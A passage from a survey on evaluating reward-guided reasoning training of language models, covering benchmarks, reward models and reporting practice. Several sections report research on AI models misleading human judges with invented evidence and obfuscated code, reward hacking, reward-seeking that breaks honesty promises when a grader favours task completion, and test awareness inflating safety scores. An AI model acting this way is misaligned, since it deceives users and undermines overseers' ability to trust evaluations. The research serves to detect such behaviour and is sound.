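*General-Reasoner* (2025) applied GRPO directly to base models, also with a language model as the checker. It reports strong results across many subjects without any loss in maths. But such a checker takes up memory during training, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) therefore drops the checker and trains the policy to make the reference answer more likely. If one chain of reasoning makes the reference answer 60% likely and another only 20%, training favours the first. This method matched or beat training with a checker on MMLU-Pro and other tests.

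Another approach learns the reward from worked solutions. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model to separate good solutions from bad ones while the policy trained against it. The good set held the demonstrations and any policy answers that reached the same final answer. The bad set held policy answers that reached a different one, along with demonstrations into which the team had inserted errors. The table compares this method, with one score per answer, with imitation of the demonstrations and with an ordinary answer check:

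| Model and test | Imitation | Learned reward | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |

The learned reward beat imitation by about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, the differences were +0.4, −3.9 and +1.7 points, and only the 3.9-point loss exceeded sampling error. The plain answer check did better than the learned reward in all six rows. The learned reward relies on something close to an answer key, since it sorts the policy's answers by whether they agree with the demonstration. In a test on a smaller model, removing that comparison cut GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 31%.

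The models that outscored imitation may not have improved on the starting checkpoint. In the POLAR study, Dou and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 91.1% on GSM8K and 55.3% on MMLU-Pro before any training, higher than every Qwen2.5-7B result in the table. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two evaluations used different settings, and Fanconi and colleagues ran their models with weights compressed to 4 bits. But imitation may have lowered the models' scores, and if so, part of the learned reward's advantage is only that it avoided that drop.

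The evidence so far suggests that rewards improve reasoning on knowledge tests more than they improve recall. Several of these methods report gains on MMLU-Pro, which is weighted towards reasoning. *RLPR* (2025), which also trains without a checker and only on non-maths questions, describes the test the same way. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on the other tests but not on TriviaQA, and Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths left non-maths scores nearly unchanged. This evidence is indirect, because a single MMLU-Pro average mixes reasoning and recall questions. A developer who claims that a reward added knowledge should show a gain on recall-only questions about facts that don't appear in the training questions or their reference answers.

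## What the scores say about alignment

Developers often present reward-guided training as a way to align a model and cite stable benchmark scores in support. They argue roughly that the reward model represents what people want, so a trained policy that scores higher under it while keeping its GSM8K and MMLU scores is better aligned and no less capable.

GSM8K and MMLU can show whether the reward tracks correctness on questions with an answer key, and whether the policy kept its general ability, meaning little or no alignment tax. They can't show whether the policy is honest or why it gives its answers. On the florist problem, a confident wrong answer of 22 scores zero, and so does a response of "I'm not sure." A policy that solves the problem to help the user scores the same as one that solves it only because the answer will be checked. The benchmarks also can't show how the policy behaves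 when nobody is checking, because they check every answer.

### What a correctness test can expose

GSM8K problems have known answers, so a developer can compare a reward model's scores with the correct results. Most other qualities people want in an answer can't be checked against an answer key. If the reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone than to the right number, a policy trained hard enough against it will tend to earn more reward while its GSM8K score stays flat or falls. The reward model in Singh and colleagues' pilot failed this kind of test, as did two of the reward models in the POLAR study. A reward model that scores style above correctness in arithmetic is hard to trust on medical advice, where most answers can't be checked this way.

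A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose half of a developer's candidate reward models are sound, and policies keep their GSM8K scores 95% of the time when trained with a sound reward model and 60% of the time when trained with a flawed one. A drop in the score then lowers the chance that the reward model is sound from 50% to 11%, while a steady score raises it only to 61%.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains mathematically why a correct answer doesn't settle how the model reached it. When the reward depends only on the final answer, many policies tie for best. One derives the answer, and another reaches it by a shortcut and then makes up a justification. Xu proves that a small change in the reward changes the best achievable total reward only slightly but can switch the best policy from one of these to another.

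The formula for the optimal policy from the first section shows the size of the effect. Suppose the starting checkpoint writes real derivations and made-up ones equally often, and both end in the right number. The reward model gives the made-up ones 0.01 more because they sound more assured. With no KL term, the optimal policy always writes the made-up kind. With a β of 0.04, it does so 56% of the time. Its GSM8K score is 100% in both cases. (Xu's own remedy is a bonus for randomness, which has a similar steadying effect but makes the policy less decisive.)

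### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the alignment tests a developer might add to the results table largely measure the same thing as GSM8K and MMLU.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, and rescaled the tests so that each had the same mean and spread. They then found the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across the models, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability score.

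MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common measures of alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations by standards close to people's preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%.

Ren and colleagues point out that capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Correlation with the capability score itself is a stricter comparison. If that score captures 71% of the variation, a typical capability test should correlate with it at about √0.71, or 84%. MT-Bench comes close to that, and Chatbot Arena falls well short. The estimates are rough, because with 26 models a correlation of 62% has a 95% interval from about 30% to 80%.

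Scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, also correlated strongly with capability. Scores on tests of social bias and on MACHIAVELLI, which counts harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games, did not. More capable models did worse on WMDP, where knowledge useful for making weapons counts as unsafe. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation means only that a test measures something other than general ability, not that the test is good.

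Scores on GSM8K and MT-Bench are correlated across models, so a developer who counts a policy's gains on both may be counting one improvement twice. But a single training run can depart from that pattern. People much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, although InstructGPT scored lower on several capability tests. To account for capability when judging a safety score, a developer can estimate how the score usually changes with capability. If comparable models gain half a point on an honesty test for each point of capability, a policy that gains 6 points of capability should gain about 3 of honesty. A policy that gains 4 has gained about 1 point more than expected.

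### Answers that convince without being correct

People's approval of a model's answers can rise even when the model's ability doesn't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness on the same answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They counted an answer as approved if a person with limited time judged it correct.

One task was QuALITY, which asks questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question was cut down to two options, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, once using a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and once using one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments. The other task was APPS, a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 checks per problem. For APPS, the training reward was based on whether the program passed the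 two easiest checks, because a pilot study had found that people mostly tested programs with two or three simple cases.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

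| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest checks | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

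Correctness barely changed. In the first row it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The trained question-answering policies invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. When the team trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

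### How much of the result came from the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, raises a serious objection to that paper's question-answering results. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The policy was given so little of the passage that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from it. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could teach the policy little except persuasion. In reruns of the original code, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

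Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model after giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original training. When they restored the missing-passage faults but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, while the older model or prompt contributed to the original decline.

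The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. But those judges had other help, and the paper doesn't mention the restriction. The faults were milder on the programming task, where the policy saw a shortened version of roughly a third of the problems. Fluri and colleagues did not rerun that task, the task-specific reward model or the human study, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

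The human judgments remain good evidence about the policies that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained, since the readers did have the passages. But the objection undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such policies, or effects of this size. The case also supports correctness tests. Random guessing scores 50% on two-option questions, so accuracy alone showed that the policy had learned nothing useful, regardless of the reward and the readers' judgments.

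On GSM8K, the same method would mean hiding the answer key, giving people a short time to judge each solution, and counting the wrong ones they accept. Suppose training raises accuracy from 78% to 85%, but also raises the share of wrong solutions that people accept from 30% to 60%. Even though accuracy improved, the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted would rise from 6.6% (22% × 30%) to 9% (15% × 60%).

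### Right answers for the grader's sake

A policy can also answer correctly because it expects a grader to reward correct answers, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking with a programming example. A model notices that it could cheat on the tests, but writes proper code because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. This model is seeking reward but not hacking. It might not write proper code when it expects no grader, or a careless one.

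Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research devised a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developer's intentions, because the grader usually rewards what the developer intends. The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and measured how much its behaviour changed to match.

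Two copies of a model were each trained on invented documents written like ordinary web text. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead works badly, because models may not believe it or may recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and chose the user's preferred code style.

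Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. These are the shares of about 300 attempts in which each copy broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap (points) |
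|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a task-focused grader didn't make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developer's leadership now supposedly preferred the opposite.

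Later checkpoints might simply absorb documents better, which would widen any gap. To check this, the team used documents that set different authorities against each other over harmless coding habits, such as the choice between two kinds of loop. According to OpenAI's account of the study, forcing a choice also stops a habit from becoming more common merely because the documents mention it. Over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, the developer and a fictional EU law, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. In a separate comparison, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

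In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), the team describes weaknesses in its method. Training on documents can change a model in other ways, and the team never broadly compared the models' behaviour on unrelated prompts before and after that training. The results also can't distinguish a model that treats approval as its goal from one that uses approval to protect some other goal, which would be far more worrying. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

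### The replication on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the same approach on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect.

One explanation is that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The two runs differed in model, tasks and preparation, and Olmo 3 had gone through supervised training and DPO before training on verifiable rewards. Another explanation is that the planted beliefs never affected behaviour. In its own work, Højmark's team found that models could state the grader's preference when asked but often failed to recall it during a task. A model that failed to recall the preference would show no gap, however much it cared about graders. For the Olmo result to count strongly against the effect, the copies would need to use the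 planted beliefs while working, and the interval around the gap would need to exclude gaps similar to o3's.

The o3 study has better controls, including opposing authorities and models deliberately trained to optimise for the grader. But outsiders can't rerun it on the same checkpoints, whereas vigji has published the code, the documents and every output. The studies make it likely that capability training increased reward-seeking in one large run, but they don't establish how general this effect is. Olmo 3 is the closer precedent for a developer training a small open model on maths problems.

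Olmo's training did affect a related behaviour. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose with supervised training, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with verifiable rewards. It roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, whose 32-billion-parameter versions differ only in about three more weeks of that last stage. A model that notices a test may behave better during it than it otherwise would, though noticing a test is different from serving the grader. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that such awareness inflates measured safety.

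### What to measure alongside GSM8K and MMLU

Each of the following applies to both the starting checkpoint and the trained policy.

- **Wrong answers that people accept.** With 100 wrong solutions from each model, a rise from 30% to 60% would be unmistakable, but a rise from 30% to 35% would be lost in the noise. The judges should not see the answer key or know which model wrote a solution.

- **Willingness to admit uncertainty.** Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 1. A policy with 85% right and 15% wrong scores 70 out of 100. One with 80% right, 15% unsure and 5% wrong scores 75, although GSM8K ranks it 5 points lower. The evaluator can also remove a necessary fact, such as the number of vases in the florist problem, and count how often the policy invents an answer.

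- **Safety tests that don't follow ability.** Harmful choices in MACHIAVELLI are a better addition than MT-Bench if the developer already has GSM8K and MMLU scores. The most useful tests resemble the policy's intended use.

- **Sensitivity to the grader.** This needs two further training runs for every checkpoint, so it suits large projects better than small ones. It also needs a pair of authorities that doesn't include the grader, and a check that the model draws on the planted belief during the task. Reading the model's reasoning is cheaper but incomplete. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of o3 transcripts, while 39–42% ended in an action aimed at the grader.

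- **Awareness of being tested.** The evaluator can count how often the written reasoning mentions a test, and compare safety scores with and without such mentions. If a policy's safety score rises by 5 points while these mentions double, some of the rise may come from recognising the test. A model can also recognise a test without writing so, which makes the count a minimum.

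## Reporting the result

Readers can't spot most of the errors described so far unless the write-up is detailed enough, and researchers haven't agreed on what to include. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". For training with answer checkers, Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details to report, based on the 58 studies in their synthesis.

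### The reporting list

Each row is one item from the list, with the error it would expose. The figures come from studies in the synthesis.

| What to report | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| The training checker's name, version and extraction settings | Results that depend on a setting. Two configurations of one checker disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten correct answers |
| How much of each answer the checker judges, and how long its own output can be | Differences between two checkers that share a name |
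| The grader used in testing, named separately | A gain that appears under only one grader |
| The checker's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's answers, at the start and end of training | A checker that gets worse as the policy changes. One caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a strong model's |
| Separate tests of the two kinds of error | False positives, which usually do more harm than false negatives at the same J |
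| Attempts to fool a language-model checker | A judge that approves empty answers. Some approved a single colon |
| The share of empty or unusable answers | Collapse into answers with no solution |
| True accuracy beside the training reward | Reward hacking. In one run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best | A lucky peak, or a decline after it |
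| Pass@k beside pass@1 | A narrower range of solvable problems |
| Several seeds, or the variance | A method that often fails |
| Evidence of progress other than entropy (how varied the outputs are) | A run that stays varied without improving |
| More than one model family | A gain specific to Qwen models |
| Runs with random and format rewards | A gain that doesn't depend on knowing the right answers |
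| Tests newer than the model, and a contamination test | Memorised answers |
| Results by problem and by category | Losses that gains elsewhere cancel out |
| Accuracy of the rewards, if the policy's majority vote replaces the answer key | A reward that rises as it becomes less accurate |
| A check of the answer key | Correct answers marked wrong |
| Removal of reward hacks from imitation data | Inherited hacking. When 1.2% of the examples contained hacks, two of six models began hacking within 100 steps |
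| The checker's verdicts and the code | Mistakes that outsiders couldn't otherwise find |

The testing grader needs its own row because it can affect the reported result more than the training does. When Lyu applied several public extractors to the same outputs, the largest and smallest gains for a given pair of models differed by a median of 15 points.

Results for individual problems can show damage that accuracy does not. In one study of training on majority votes, three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a policy becomes more reliable on the problems it already usually solves.

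The table has a row on majority votes because vote accuracy is a poor guide to reward accuracy. At the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer that disagrees with a wrong majority still correctly gets zero. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

Gupta and Joshi concentrate on the checker, so their list doesn't include the starting checkpoint's score under the same grader or the compute each method used. It also mostly leaves out learned preference models, for which a developer can report ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers from the start and end of training.

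Chandak and colleagues also ask developers to release the trained checkpoints and every individual answer, which would let outsiders re-score both models.

### Summaries that mislead

A developer can correctly report a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% as a gain of 3 percentage points, a 3.6% relative improvement, or an 18% cut in errors. The cut in errors sounds the most impressive, especially when accuracy is already high. Going from 95% to 96% on GSM8K cuts errors by 20% but adds only 13 correct answers.

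Writing percentage points with a per cent sign also causes confusion. The abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, which Chandak and colleagues quote, gives the gain from random rewards as 21.4% "in absolute points". Without those words, a reader could take the figure as a relative increase, from 49.4% to 60.0%, when the score rose to 70.8%.

An average score can rise even when a policy gets worse on most of the test. If a policy gains 4 points on 3,000 MMLU questions that need calculation and loses 1 point on the other 11,079, its overall score rises by 0.07 points. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a form that gives each group's size and its score with an interval, and states whether the groups were fixed before or after scoring. Averages over several tests usually give a small test the same weight as a large one. In such an average of GSM8K, MMLU and the 30-problem AIME, one more correct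 answer on AIME adds as much as 44 more on GSM8K.

Copied figures can contain another team's mistakes. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examines five methods that combine imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage. Papers on these methods had reported better results than the usual supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but several of their supervised baselines came from software with two bugs. One bug made the optimizer use only the first part of each batch, and the other gave each part equal weight regardless of how many tokens it contained. Fixing both raised a supervised 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0.

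The Prefix-RFT paper took its baselines from the paper on LUFFY, another of the five methods, so they contained the same error. Prefix-RFT's published average on six maths tests was 51.8, but supervised training alone scored 52.2 when Limozin and colleagues ran it correctly. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training raised the average to 57.0, 3.8 points above the best of the five methods.

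That 3.8-point lead also needs some caution. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five methods, once each, and copied the scores of the other three. LUFFY averaged 50.1 in its own paper and 46.3 when they retrained it, a difference as large as the lead. Other methods also scored higher than the leader on two of the six tests. The bugs show that the published comparisons were unfair, but not precisely how the methods rank.

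Weak baselines are also common outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers under-reported how well the standard methods did.

A write-up can also credit one training stage with gains that came from several. Limozin and colleagues avoid this by reporting 52.2 after supervised training and 57.0 after reinforcement learning, so readers can see that reinforcement learning added 4.8 points. Reporting a score after each stage takes more work when there are eight stages.

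### Rufus-Air, an eight-stage example

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe how a team at Amazon trained a public 106-billion-parameter base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Supervised training came first, followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning. They compared each of those seven with the checkpoint it started from. Here is one test from each:

| Stage | Test | Before | After | Finished model |
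|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4* |
| Instruction following | IFBench (precise instructions) | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| General tool use | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3* |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
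| Learned preference reward | Arena-Hard (difficult open-ended prompts) | 83.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

(*Different evaluation settings from the two columns before it.)

Reporting results by stage shows where a large gain came from. The finished model beats GLM-4.5-Air, the base model's official trained version, by 43.3 points on IFBench. Supervised training accounted for 24.2 points of that lead. The reasoning and coding stages added 6.0 points, the instruction-following stage added 14.0, and later stages lost 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed 19.1 points, and crediting it with the whole lead would more than double that figure.

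The finished model's column shows which gains lasted. The coding-agent stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 2.2 points, or 11 of 500 problems, but the finished model's score was back at 65.6. Chang and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two later stages caused the drop, because they didn't run the test between those stages. A rise and fall of that size could also be noise.

Their summary table has eight stage rows and sixteen tests, but only 32 of the 128 cells contain a score. The blanks can hide side effects. The GPQA score was 73.5 after the reasoning stage, but is missing from the coding row. A separate table lists 67.9 for the coding checkpoint, which would be a loss of 5.6 points. However, the next checkpoint has GPQA scores of 71.1 and 73.4 in different tables, so differences between evaluations may explain part of the loss. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general reporting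 template, suggests explaining any field left empty.

The coding gain may also be slightly too high, because the team kept the training checkpoint that scored highest on LiveCodeBench and then reported the gain on the same test.

Chang and colleagues describe their search for leaked test questions in unusual detail. For ten of the tests, they took about 20 eight-word phrases from each question and removed any training example that contained at least half of one question's phrases. This removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 matched one test of command-line tasks. Stricter searches for maths and science questions removed another 658, including borderline cases. In total, they removed 4,187 of the 9 million supervised examples, or under 0.05%. They also report keeping 11,874 apparent matches with SWE-bench and explain that the shared text was generic testing code, so readers can question that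 decision.

The main comparison covers ten models. The team ran four of them under one set-up, and an appendix gives the source of every score for the other six. Scores for the same model can differ considerably between sources. The appendix lists three scores for one Qwen model on AIME 2025 (92.9, 90.4 and 89.5) and two for one OpenAI model on a test of multi-turn conversation (58.3 and 45.3), each from a different source.

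Rufus-Air leads GLM-4.5-Air by an average of 16.3 points over the 20 tests in that comparison. The average alone would not show that Rufus-Air trails by 7.3 points in creative writing, or that a single customer-service test accounts for 3 of the 16.3 points. Chang and colleagues print all 20 results and mention the creative-writing deficit in the text.

The paper reports no results on GSM8K or MMLU. The model scored about 90% on AIME after supervised training, so GSM8K would almost certainly have been too easy to show any improvement.

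### One result written up twice

Here is an invented result as a bare headline:

> GSM8K improves from 83 to 86.

And here it is in full:

> We trained Model-7B with GRPO for 500 steps on GSM8K's training problems, using reward model R-8B (version 2). Test accuracy rose from 83.0% to 86.0%, a gain of 3.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.8), with 98 problems newly solved and 59 newly failed. Two more training seeds gained 2.1 and 3.4 points. The best checkpoint scored 86.9%, but we report the last. Before and after training, the model answered each problem once at temperature 0.6, and the last-number extractor found an answer in 99% of outputs. Training with a plain answer check instead of R-8B, at equal compute, reached 85.7%. On GSM1k the gain was 2.5 points. Pass@64 stayed at 97%. R-8B ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 76% of pairs at the start of training and 68% at the end.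 MMLU accuracy, scored by option probabilities, changed by −0.2 points (90% interval −0.7 to +0.3). All answers and code are public.

The full version shows that a plain answer check gained 2.7 points, 0.3 less than the reward model, a difference of about four problems. A reader who saw only the headline would probably credit the reward model with all 3 points. The improvement looks real, because all three seeds gained and most of the gain carried over to GSM1k. But pass@64 gives no sign that the policy can solve new problems, and the reward model's falling accuracy is a reason to look for reward hacking before training longer. The reader can also see what is missing, such as a second model family and a run with random rewards.

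### When to report GSM8K and MMLU

GSM8K is still worth reporting as a main result when the starting checkpoint has room to improve. If the model already scores 95% before training, GSM8K only checks that training hasn't broken basic arithmetic, and a developer can put the result in an appendix with the GSM8K-Platinum score.

MMLU remains useful for longer because its score varies little between runs. Lambert gives the typical standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model as 0.22 points for MMLU, compared with 0.88 for IFEval and 1.48 for GPQA. The difference between two MMLU runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so a 1-point drop after training is unlikely to be due to variation between runs. Lambert also advises treating a 1-point gap between two companies' announcements as noise, but the companies' prompts and software also differ.

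The tests to put beside them depend on the model:

| Question | Model with room to improve | Model near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Has its maths improved? | GSM8K and GSM1k | New competition problems, averaged over many samples |
| Has it kept its knowledge? | MMLU | MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with GPQA over repeated runs |
| Has it kept its other abilities? | IFEval and a simple coding test | LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and tool-use tests |

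Scores on competition maths are approaching their ceiling. Chang and colleagues' model started at about 90% on AIME, so they used the benchmark only to check for losses during the reasoning stage. Two runs on the same checkpoint differed by 4.6 points.

Tests of long tasks leave more room for improvement, but Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern set of tests can cost over $100,000. Few developers can afford that after every training stage. MMLU is cheap enough to run after each one, which would have given the Rufus-Air table one complete column.
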